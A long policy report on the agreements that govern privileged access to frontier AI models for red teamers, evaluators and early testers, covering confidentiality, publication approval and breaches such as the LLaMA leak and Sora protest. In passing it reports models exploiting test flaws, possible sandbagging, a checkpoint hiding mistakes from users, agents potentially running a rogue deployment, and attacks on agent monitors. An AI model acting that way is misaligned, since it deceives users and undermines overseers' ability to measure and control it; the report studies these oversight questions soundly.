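# Enforcing access agreements for AI red teamers, external evaluators and early testers

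## Who gets privileged access to AI models, and what the agreements protect

Companies that build advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, give selected outsiders access that the public doesn't have. These outsiders may use a model before its release, use a version with fewer safeguards, or study the model's internal computations. Anyone with such access is called a tester, and the contract or terms governing it are called an access agreement. A typical agreement requires the tester to keep certain information secret, get the company's consent before publishing, limit access to approved people and purposes, and run tests securely. Enforcement includes anything that upholds these duties in practice, from login systems that block unapproved people to lawsuits over leaks.

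### Kinds of tester

External evaluators are organisations outside the developer that measure a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. They include the nonprofit METR, the cybersecurity firm Irregular, and Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, both government bodies, do similar work under agreements that OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes as voluntary.

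Evaluators receive different kinds of access depending on what they are testing. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company gave evaluators of GPT-5 early checkpoints (versions of the model saved during development) and some of its own test results. Where they needed it, they also got zero data retention, meaning that OpenAI did not keep their prompts or the model's outputs. Evaluators of cybersecurity and biological risks tested the model both with and without its safety measures. Several others could read its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers, which let them look for signs that it was underperforming on purpose.

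Red teamers try to make a model fail or cause harm so that the developer can fix the flaw. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) includes individual experts, academic groups and specialist firms among them. More than 100 red teamers worked on GPT-4o before its launch in 2024. They had access for several months to snapshots of the model from different stages of training and safety work, according to OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Early testers are a looser group of customers, artists and other users who try a model on their own work before its public release. Nearly 200 "early-access partners" did so for GPT-5.5, according to a passage of OpenAI's documentation reproduced by the analysis site ConductAtlas.

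Academics have had a harder time. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, examined six developers and found that each acted as gatekeeper to its own access programmes, free to favour research that suited its priorities or threatened it less commercially. Many researchers could query and fine-tune a model but could not study the base model underneath, or the filters around it. One proposed remedy is structured access, a controlled interface through which a researcher can examine a model in some depth while the weights stay with the developer. (The weights are the learned numbers that make up a model; whoever holds a copy can run it without the developer.)

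The newest arrangement puts evaluators inside the company. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team what its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". The team's six members use company equipment in company offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models). Depending on the task, these assessors may get checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff, according to OpenAI's list as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

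OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the company's embedded assessment pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce, one of the participants, also says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It has six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves each member of the Transluce team and decides on every request for more access.

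### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Evaluators classify access by how much of a model's internals a tester can see. With black-box access, the tester can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, and white-box access gives full access to them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) combines this scale with two other things an evaluator needs, information about the model and time to test it, to define three access levels. Each level includes everything in the one before.

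| Level | What the tester can do with the model | What the developer discloses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Query checkpoints and versions without refusal training; read the chain of thought; switch safety filters on and off | Broad facts about training data, the system prompt, assertions about internal test results, safety measures | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Also fine-tune on the tester's own data, change how the model picks words, see the probability of each word | Also detailed descriptions of internal test methods and the settings used in deployment | At least 20 business days |
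| AL3 (white-box) | Also read and alter internal states, use gradients, fine-tune towards any chosen objective, inspect the filters directly | Also the make-up of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

The paper matches these levels to three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI: best practice, the state of the art, and methods more innovative than that. This match is the paper's own interpretation of a loosely worded text. Access has sometimes fallen short of even AL1, at least in the time allowed. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, had a week or less.

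Shallower access on this scale is not necessarily safer. A model without refusals counts as black-box access because the tester sees only inputs and outputs, yet in the wrong hands it may be more dangerous than a view of some internal numbers. The term "white-box" also leaves open whether the tester holds a copy of the weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes access to weights in its definition, while Charnock and colleagues point out that a tester can do white-box work through an interface, without the model leaving the developer's servers. The difference matters for enforcement because a developer can shut off an interface but cannot take back a copy of the weights.

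Testers with deeper access can find things that tests from the outside miss. Suppose a model gives one dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who samples 1,000 answers has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing it. A tester who can read the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word can calculate the likelihood of that answer directly, provided they know what answer to look for. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed but not removed, and examining a model's internal activity can reveal that it is hiding what it can do. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model come too late for some of the worst risks, since a misaligned model could already have done damage while the company was using it internally.

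The same tools are also more useful to a thief. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and aspects of its design. Records of a fine-tuning experiment may show how to defeat the safeguards, and an attacker with enough access to internal states might reconstruct parts of the model. An evaluator who works for several developers can also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely and AL2 "clearly within reach" for today's companies, given safeguards that other industries already use. That inference is reasonable, but it rests on experience with auditors and inspectors in those industries rather than on a track record of AI testers. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator with white-box access to a closed model. Goodfire's pilot, in which its researchers are to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models,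 suggests that this has begun to change.

### What a violation looks like, and who pays for it

Anthropic says it does not publish everything its evaluators see because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Access agreements protect both kinds of information. They also protect people outside the agreement, since a powerful model being tested can do harm beyond the test. Four kinds of violation follow from this, and they need different defences.

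The most familiar breach is disclosing secrets, which can happen by accident. METR (2026), in its confidentiality rules, warns staff about revealing names in calendar entries, which appear on the screens outside meeting rooms. It also warns them about confirming that METR does *not* have access to some model, since this helps the listener work out by elimination which models it does have. Slips like these mainly hurt the AI company, which loses control over its plans and possibly an advantage over competitors. Disclosure harms the public when the secret is a working method for getting past a model's safeguards.

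Sharing access with others is a separate breach, even if no secrets leak. If a member of Transluce's approved team lent a login to a colleague whom OpenAI had not vetted, OpenAI would no longer know who was using its unreleased models, even if the colleague did only honest research. At that point the harm is to the company, but it extends to the public if the login gives access to a version with reduced safeguards and is passed on to more people.

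The intended tester may also use the access for a forbidden purpose. Charnock and colleagues imagine a malicious evaluator who plans a cyberattack with a model that does not refuse requests, harming whoever the attack hits. Commercial misuse is less dramatic and probably more tempting. Ahmad and colleagues worry that early access gives red teamers with business interests of their own an unfair head start over competitors without it.

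Finally, a tester can fail to secure the test. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a configuration error had let models reach the internet from a test environment that Irregular had meant to isolate. This kind of failure can happen by accident, and it puts third parties at risk because a model may mistake their real systems for part of the exercise.

### Promises, barriers and prohibitions

Companies have three rather different means of preventing all this, and discussions of "enforcement" often run them together.

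A contractual promise is a tester's commitment to do or not do something. It can cover almost any conduct, including conduct that no machine could detect, but it binds only those who made it, and the company can usually act on a breach only after learning of it. Companies therefore tend to require the organizations they contract with to obtain promises from their own workers. OpenAI's published security terms for suppliers require each supplier to verify its workers' identities, screen their backgrounds where the law allows, and bind them to confidentiality. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, adds that outside assessors must demonstrate that they can handle privileged access before they get any.

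A technical barrier makes a violation difficult regardless of what the tester has promised. At METR, only the researchers on a given evaluation can generate or see the model's outputs, and most systems accept logins only from approved devices. Developers can also issue temporary accounts that expire automatically. Such barriers control who can access a model better than they control what people do with what they have learned, so METR also takes non-technical precautions. Staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, even when both people know which model it is, and new recruits practise deflecting questions in mock interviews.

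Legal prohibitions, such as laws on trade secrets and unauthorised computer use, apply whether or not anyone has signed an agreement. If a tester photographs an unreleased model's answers and sends the picture to a journalist, the tester has broken a promise, and no barrier on the developer's servers could have prevented the photograph. The journalist has promised nothing, so any claim against the journalist would have to come from general law, and the outcome may differ between countries. Prohibitions can also affect people acting in good faith. Harrington and Vermeulen found that the assurances developers offer to good-faith researchers may be too weak to stop fear of legal action from discouraging useful work.

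### What the public record leaves out

Most access agreements are secret, often because their own terms require it. Under the contract excerpts OpenAI has published, testers must keep "the terms and conditions of this Agreement" confidential. The existence of a relationship may also be secret. METR classifies its dealings with developers as sensitive information, and *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments without naming the assessors. Charnock and colleagues had to base their access levels on public information alone, and they acknowledge that actual access may differ.

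The record therefore consists of excerpts, company statements, leaks and testers' own accounts. Testers' accounts have improved. Transluce published its main conditions before starting work, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the limits of Apollo's work publicly as an essential part of its deal with OpenAI. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to be open about the nature of their access and the broader terms of an evaluation. But evaluators who can disclose their terms may still be unable to publish their evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though METR could report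 its main conclusions freely and had secured the right to say that this evidence had been redacted.

The gap is even wider for violations. A leak to the press is public by definition, but a shared password or a quiet settlement may never come to light, and neither party has much reason to publicise it. The known cases therefore overrepresent breaches that happen in public. They are useful for understanding how agreements fail, but not for estimating how often.

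## Confidentiality and the approval of publications

In an appendix to its November 2025 post on external testing, OpenAI printed three passages from its contracts with organisations that test its models before release. The passages set out what a tester must keep secret and who decides what the tester may publish. OpenAI describes them as illustrative, and they seem to come from more than one contract. Two bind a "Supplier". The other refers to a "Researcher" and a "Receiving Party", and it gives that party more freedom. The supplier and researcher terms differ on several points that matter to an evaluator with unfavourable findings.

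### What the contracts keep secret

Under the supplier terms, confidential information includes anything about OpenAI's business, technology or research that the supplier learns through the work. The agreement is also confidential, so an evaluator who objects to a clause cannot quote it in public unless OpenAI has already done so. Confidential information even includes the supplier's own "Work Product", which presumably means the test results, transcripts and analysis that the evaluator produces. Some of this work may not belong to the evaluator. The supplier either keeps the right to use it for research or gets that right back from OpenAI under a licence, which would make sense only if OpenAI owned the work.

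A separate definition covers any "Non-Public Model", meaning any OpenAI model, including individual versions and snapshots, that the general public cannot use on the date the supplier proposes to publish. Everything such a model outputs is confidential, as is any work the supplier creates by using it. A model can leave this category when OpenAI releases it, but many snapshots are never released. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. If METR's agreement used the same definition, the model's release would have changed the status of results from the final checkpoint only. This is awkward for research on dangerous capabilities, which often relies on versions the public will never get.

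The supplier must hold all this in strict confidence, protect it with suitable procedures and use it only to perform services for OpenAI. Such duties can affect what evaluators say as well as their written reports. METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, and its staff may use only public information when they comment on AI developers. They may point out that a company's safety policy lacks some component METR recommends. Outside official communications, they should avoid saying that no company has a model close to some capability, because a listener could assume the remark is based on inside knowledge.

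The supplier terms set three conditions for publication. The use must be non-commercial, it must not disclose confidential information without OpenAI's prior written permission, and the supplier must submit the work "for review and approval in writing" before any publication or disclosure. The approval requirement applies even to a paper that contains no confidential information. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause does not limit it to those grounds. The clause also does not set a deadline or require OpenAI to give reasons, so the company could in principle block a report by not answering. Other parts of the contracts may fill these gaps. The ban on commercial use is a separate problem for firms that sell evaluations, because a published report also advertises the firm.

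Both sets of terms exempt information that is already public through no fault of the tester, that the tester already had, or that a third party was entitled to pass on. The researcher terms also exempt information that the tester developed independently, provided the people who developed it had no access to OpenAI's secrets. The tester bears most of the burden of proof and must be able to demonstrate or document that they already had the information. An evaluator with a private set of test questions would therefore benefit from recording the questions before the contract begins.

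The researcher terms also permit disclosures that a law or court requires, as long as the tester tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. This exception does not clearly cover a tester who alerts a regulator on their own initiative, and in that case whistleblower law may matter more than the contract.

Two further exceptions appear only in the researcher terms. Researchers may publish non-commercial work without approval if the results come from a version of the technology that OpenAI has made generally available. The duty of secrecy also expires two years after information is disclosed, unless the information is a trade secret, in which case the duty lasts as long as the secret does. Trade-secret law generally protects information that has economic value because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Training methods easily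 fit this description. It is a weaker fit for the fact that a discarded checkpoint lied to its users, though a company might argue that rivals could learn something from it.

A finding about GPT-4o that could not be published for two years, until August 2026, would have been mainly of historical interest by then. The dated list of evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* shows that, after its August 2024 report on GPT-4o, METR published seven more reports covering OpenAI models by June 2026.

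### A finding about checkpoint A and the release of checkpoint B

Suppose an evaluator gets access to checkpoint A in March 2027 and finds that the model hides a mistake from the user in 12 percent of 1,000 test runs. The evaluator tells the company, which trains the model further and releases checkpoint B in May. The evaluator repeats the test on B, and the rate is 3 percent. If the company uses OpenAI's published terms, the evaluator has the following options.

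| What the evaluator wants to publish | Supplier terms | Researcher terms |
|---|---|---|
| The 12 percent rate for A | Only with written approval; the published excerpts contain no expiry date | With written approval, or from March 2029 if the finding is not a trade secret |
| The 3 percent rate for B, from tests under the contract | Only with written approval, even after B's release | No approval needed after B's release, if the work is non-commercial |
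| The fall from 12 to 3 percent | Only with written approval | As for A, because the comparison reveals A's result |

B's release does not lift the restriction on publishing the result for A, because A is a separate snapshot that the public still cannot use. Wherever the table requires approval, the company decides, and it may approve one figure without the other.

The evaluator has a way around this for B. OpenAI stated in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that evaluators need no approval to publish results on a deployed model if they run their evaluations independently. The evaluator could therefore open an ordinary account in May, test B and publish the 3 percent figure. Even this is a little uncertain under a strict reading of the supplier terms, which allow suppliers to use confidential information only to perform services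 for OpenAI. A test that the evaluator designed because of something it saw in A arguably uses such information. It would be safer for the evaluator to use a test that existed before it saw A, or to have a colleague who knows nothing about A do the work.

The 3 percent figure would be correct, but readers would not learn that the model had been four times as deceptive two months earlier. They would therefore not know to ask whether further training removed the tendency or only taught the model to behave well on this kind of test. The company could fairly object that nobody outside it will ever use A, and that a headline about A's 12 percent rate could mislead people about B.

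Meanwhile the company can publish its own account. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has the final say over which outside evaluation results appear in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. It shows evaluators any summary of their work before publication. An evaluator who found the summary too favorable could object privately, but under the supplier terms it would need OpenAI's approval to object publicly using evidence from the evaluation. Apollo Research's newer agreement for embedded work at least allows Apollo to explain the limits of its work.

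### Review at other companies and institutes

Most public information about Anthropic's terms comes from METR's accounts of working under them. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Under a mutual non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic reviewed the text before publication, mainly to redact sensitive information, and METR was free to indicate any redactions. Anthropic also had a general power to veto publication. METR attributed this to the process still being a pilot, and it wants future agreements to allow redactions only. METR could tell the public about the review while it was under way, so if Anthropic had used its veto, outsiders would have known that a review existed and could have asked what happened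 to it.

Anthropic made no redactions to METR's critical review and did not use its veto. METR agreed that the risk was very low but concluded that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, and the most sceptical answer they could choose was a chance below 50 percent. METR also learned that one respondent had never directly answered the key question, even though Anthropic had reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and wrote a second version of the review to fit the corrected report. The exchange of drafts led to changes in Anthropic's report, and METR (2026) published both versions of the review on 8 May, 11 days after sending them to Anthropic.

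As an outside reviewer, METR has also checked the passages that Anthropic withholds from readers of its own reports. It received both the redacted and the unredacted drafts of a 2025 pilot report on the risk that Anthropic's models might commit sabotage, and commented on the redactions (METR, 2025). It did the same for a later report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

The loosest terms were those for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a joint exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved what non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report that no company had the right to approve. The companies received a draft one week before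 publication as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits in response. The report concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

METR made other concessions in return for this freedom. Each company could leave the exercise silently at any point before approving the use of its information, so if a fifth company had withdrawn, the public would not have known that it took part. Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR flagged this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The arrangement did not become the norm. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and reported in June 2026 that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post on the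 evaluation.

Bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for working attacks on a model's safeguards, can be stricter still. OpenAI's 2025 bounties for attacks on its biological safeguards put prompts, model outputs, findings and communications under non-disclosure. Companies have good reasons to keep a working attack secret, at least until they have fixed the flaw. Hiding the number of successful attacks, or that a flaw remained open for months, is harder to justify, but a rule that covers all "findings" covers this information too.

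Government institutes have come closer to favouring disclosure by default. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends maximum transparency, except for dangerous datasets, attack methods and test questions that would lose their value if a developer trained a model on them. The recommended level of detail depends on the audience. A developer may need the full description of a vulnerability, a government body may receive it under controls, and the public should get a general account that doesn't help an attacker. The paper also asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer. These are recommendations for good reporting, not terms that a company has signed. Governments have not agreed on what evaluators should share, and participants at a meeting that UK AISI summarised left it as "an open question".

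OpenAI's excerpts do little to protect evaluators' own secrets. Someone who tests a model through the developer's interface normally hands over the test questions in readable form, and the developer could train on them, deliberately or not. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators can ask for zero data retention, but that this is not always technically possible before a release. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a more demanding Google pilot let the auditing organisation AVERI test Gemini on prompts that Google could not see, using code redactions and hardware checks to keep each side's assets hidden from the other. AVERI still had to place some trust in Google, so the arrangement reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

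### Can a company suppress a bad result?

A right to approve publications gives a developer power over evaluators' reports on its own systems. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) argues that evaluation cannot be a credible form of governance unless evaluators have, along with access, control over publication, among other things. Its definition of independent evaluation requires that evaluators can communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer.

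Selective approval can mislead readers even when every published report is accurate. Suppose three of ten evaluations have alarming results. If the company approves all seven reassuring reports but only one of the alarming ones, readers see eight reports, one of them alarming. The apparent rate of alarming results falls from 30 percent to 12.5 percent.

A company may get a similar effect without refusing anything. METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies and that this influenced how it handled the four-company exercise. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. An editor with no stake in the relationship might have cut the same claims, and METR stands by its conclusions.

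OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and states that no payment depends on the results. METR takes no funding from AI companies, so money is a smaller part of this problem for METR than for some other assessors. However, it does use the free model access that these companies provide, and donors cannot replace access to an unreleased model.

The documented interventions so far are mostly redactions. The clearest example concerns gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI released publicly in August 2025. Before the release, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous the model could become if an attacker fine-tuned it, and METR reviewed the method. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR considered six of the 17 urgent. It judged that OpenAI had implemented five of those and partly addressed the sixth, a request for clear criteria for when a model counts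 as highly capable in a dangerous field.

On this point, METR's draft compared OpenAI's published paper with an earlier version. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it regards the content of pre-release drafts as confidential. METR did so, and reported the edit and the reason for it. METR's conclusions didn't change, and it still criticises OpenAI in the post for not publishing the criteria. But readers lost some of the evidence about how OpenAI had responded to that criticism. A confidentiality rule with an ordinary purpose can therefore remove material that happens to be embarrassing, whether or not anyone intended that.

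Anthropic removed much more from METR's October 2026 assessment. METR reports that the published text from the four-company exercise lost "a number of interesting pieces of color" that supported its main claims. None of these accounts describes a company refusing publication outright or holding back a finished report. They are weak evidence that this never happens, because under terms like OpenAI's the refused report would be confidential, and an evaluator who revealed the refusal might breach the agreement.

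Companies evidently allow a fair number of unwelcome findings to be published, although nobody outside them knows what proportion. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises in which its staff attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal AI agents, and both exercises found new vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports results that complicate its own models' scores. In METR's evaluation, GPT-5.4 at first appeared able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR discounted successes that the model had achieved by exploiting flaws in the tests. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose when a high score might lead to restrictions. The model answered correctly, but in 52 percent of samples its reasoning showed at least moderate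 signs that it suspected a test of its alignment.

The case for some form of review is strong. Evaluators see trade secrets, and a developer that could not check drafts for them would probably share less. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) already advises developers to provide only the minimum information necessary. Evaluators also handle hazardous details, and the developer may recognise a danger that the evaluator has missed. Finally, evaluators make mistakes, such as using the wrong settings or testing a faulty version, which often only the developer's engineers would notice.

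All of these reasons support a narrower power than the right to block a whole report. A company can protect trade secrets and hazardous detail by redacting specific passages. It can correct mistakes by commenting on a draft, and if the evaluator disagrees, the company can publish a reply. The four-company exercise suggests that companies can accept this limit, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part without a right to block the report. They may have agreed partly because they could withdraw silently, so the exercise does not prove that companies would accept a rule that let them redact but not withdraw.

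Readers can also cope with redactions more easily if the evaluator can describe them. METR's joint report states that, except where the text notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement tells readers whether the evaluator thinks the argument holds without the missing material, and does so without revealing secrets. Its value depends on who decides what is important. METR made that decision itself and called it subjective. A stricter rule would require a visible mark at every redaction and a broad reason such as "trade secret" or "hazardous", although in a short report even the position of a mark might reveal something confidential.

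In December 2025, Stosz, Elmgren and colleagues published AEF-1, the evaluators' own set of minimum conditions for independent outside evaluations, through the AI Evaluator Forum. METR (2025) reports that its staff contributed. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, AEF-1 requires enough technical access (at least open-ended queries, and ideally a view of the model's internals), enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time. It also requires transparency about methods, and autonomy over the evaluation's scope, methods and presentation of results. Autonomy over presentation seems compatible with redacting a trade secret, but it is hard to reconcile with a clause that lets the developer reject a report for any reason, even if the developer has never used the clause that way. However, AEF-1 is voluntary, so it binds only developers that agree to it.

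Publication rights would not be enough on their own, because a company can also prevent a bad finding by narrowing the test, withholding a version of the model, or ending access when early results look worrying. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators and developers agree on access rights before a review begins, so that the developer cannot easily restrict access halfway through or stop the evaluator from following up on a concern. It also warns that too much control over an evaluator's notes and records could undermine the assessment's independence. An evaluator that wins the right to publish without approval should therefore also check who holds the transcripts it would need to support its claims.

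## Limits on who may use the access, and how they have been broken

An access agreement also has to specify who may use the model and for what. Developers typically approve particular people or organisations, state a permitted purpose and forbid testers to give anyone else access.

Outsiders got past such limits in three well-known cases. In March 2023 someone leaked the weights of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had given to researchers. In November 2024 a group of artists opened OpenAI's video generator Sora to the public in protest. In April 2026 members of a private chat group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that the company was withholding from the public because of its hacking abilities.

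### Approved people and permitted purposes

A password or an API key (a string of characters that lets a program use a hosted model) doesn't identify the person using it. Agreements therefore make each credential personal and forbid its owner to lend it. Some developers also approve people one by one, as OpenAI does with Transluce's team. METR's approved-device rule adds a technical barrier, since a colleague who learned a password would also need an approved device.

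Limits on who may use the access are harder to enforce when contractors do the testing. A developer may hire a vendor, which hires a smaller firm, which pays an individual to test the model. The developer may have no contract with that individual, so it requires the vendor to impose the same duties on everyone further down the chain, as OpenAI does in its security terms for suppliers. If a worker then shares a login, the developer can hold the vendor responsible. But the developer relies on the vendor to notice the sharing, and the vendor has a commercial reason not to find it.

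Two programmes from 2026 chose their users in different ways. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April, selected organisations. It offered Mythos Preview to Amazon, Apple, Cisco, Google, Microsoft, a few other large firms and about 40 other organisations so that they could test and secure their own systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that institutions in about 15 countries eventually got access.

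OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, launched in February 2026, also checks individuals. Security professionals can verify their identity with OpenAI so that its safeguards interfere less with legitimate work. A company can request access for a whole team, and researchers who need more permissive models can apply to an invitation-only tier. All of them must still follow OpenAI's usage policies, which forbid stealing data and testing other people's systems without authorisation, among other things.

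Selecting organisations is simpler than verifying individuals, and a large company has a reputation to protect, but the developer then relies on each company to decide which employees get access. Verifying individuals' identities gives the developer a name to investigate after a breach, but reveals little about whether someone is planning an attack.

Developers can check who a tester is more easily than what the tester is using the access for. A request to find flaws in software looks much the same whether it comes from the team that maintains the software or from someone who wants to break into it. It can also be unclear what counts as "non-commercial research", as when a university laboratory publishes a method and founds a company on it a year later. Developers therefore rely mainly on the tester's promise to keep to the permitted purpose, and they support this by choosing testers whose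 ordinary work fits it.

An access programme can enforce a limit only if it has collected the information needed to check it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* reports that Anthropic disabled both models worldwide within hours because it had no reliable way to verify users' nationalities in real time. It gradually restored access after negotiations. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in Fortune, said the order was the first in which a government had told a developer to restrict a particular model by nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed internal controls to establish AI users' nationality.

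The order affected early testers unevenly. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept the older Mythos Preview, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access. Approving an organisation does not establish that everyone in it meets a rule about individuals, since a company like Cisco employs people of many nationalities.

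A government may also object to a tester whom the developer has approved. Before the order, the US administration had grown concerned about a South Korean telecommunications company to which Anthropic had given access to Mythos, according to an article that Rep. Liccardo's office posted. The forecasting firm FutureSearch identifies the company as SK Telecom, a Glasswing participant, and considers the label "China-linked" highly questionable. The dispute was about Anthropic's choice of tester, so better passwords or stricter rules against sharing would not have prevented it.

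### LLaMA: researchers' copies of the weights

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories could apply for the weights, and Meta decided on applications case by case. The licence covered only non-commercial research. Researchers could not transfer it, and Meta could revoke it. But once approved researchers had downloaded the model to their own machines, Meta had no technical control over those copies.

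On 3 March, a week after the announcement, a user of the anonymous message board 4chan posted a link to the weights. The link used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a file also help distribute it, so Meta had no central server to shut down. Another user proposed adding the link to LLaMA's official page on the code-sharing site GitHub, supposedly to save Meta bandwidth.

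The leaked files were easy to copy and run. The smallest model takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Compressed to four bits per parameter, it takes up about 3.5 gigabytes and can run on a laptop. A week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, free software that could compress the model and run it on a laptop.

The leak was discovered immediately because the leaker had posted the link in public. Meta told The Verge that some people had tried to get around its approval process. The company defended its release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness, and continued to give researchers access.

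Meta also sent copyright takedown notices, which ask a website to remove material that infringes the sender's copyright. In March 2023, after a notice from Meta, GitHub took down llama-dl, a project by the developer Shawn Presser that helped people download the weights. Presser said he intended to contest the notice, arguing that copyright does not protect model weights. Takedown notices work only against hosts that respond to them, and by then many people had already downloaded the weights.

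The notices may still have had some effect. They made the weights harder for casual users to find and warned businesses that Meta meant to assert its rights. A company that sells a product built on leaked weights has assets to lose and customers who may ask questions. Hobbyists, and criminals who never intend to reveal which model they use, have much less to fear.

In June 2023 the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to criticise the weak protections around the release and ask how Meta had assessed the risks beforehand. Six weeks later Meta released Llama 2, whose weights almost anyone could download and use commercially. Meta said then that it had received more than 100,000 requests for access to the original model. Vetting that many applicants carefully would have been a large undertaking, and one dishonest or careless applicant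 would have been enough to cause the leak.

It is hard to isolate how much the leak contributed to misuse, because researchers with approved copies were building on LLaMA at the same time. The leak's most visible result was a wave of hobbyist software. Stanford University's Alpaca, a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, appeared ten days after the leak. Within five months, Meta made the model its secrecy rules had protected obsolete by releasing Llama 2, and someone with bad intentions no longer needed a leaked copy. The same failure would be much more serious for a more dangerous model whose developer never intends to release the weights.

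### Sora: a protest by early testers

OpenAI showed Sora to the public in February 2024 and gave access to red teamers and to a number of artists, designers and filmmakers. The artists used the model on OpenAI's servers and never held its weights. OpenAI later described their obligations as light, saying they had to use Sora responsibly and not share confidential details while it was in development. The artists who protested said they also needed OpenAI's approval before sharing any video they had made.

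On 26 November 2024, a group calling itself PR Puppets put a page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and demonstrations. Visitors could type a description and receive a short video from Sora. The page seems to have passed their requests to OpenAI using an early tester's credentials, so the public's requests would have looked to OpenAI like heavy use by one approved artist.

The group published an open letter with the page, complaining that hundreds of artists were testing, reporting bugs and giving feedback without pay for a company worth $150 billion. A few would have their films shown after a competition, which the group considered small compensation for the publicity OpenAI received. The group called the programme "art washing", meaning that OpenAI was using artists to persuade the world that Sora was good for art. The signatories said they did not oppose AI as an artistic tool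 but objected to how OpenAI was running the programme.

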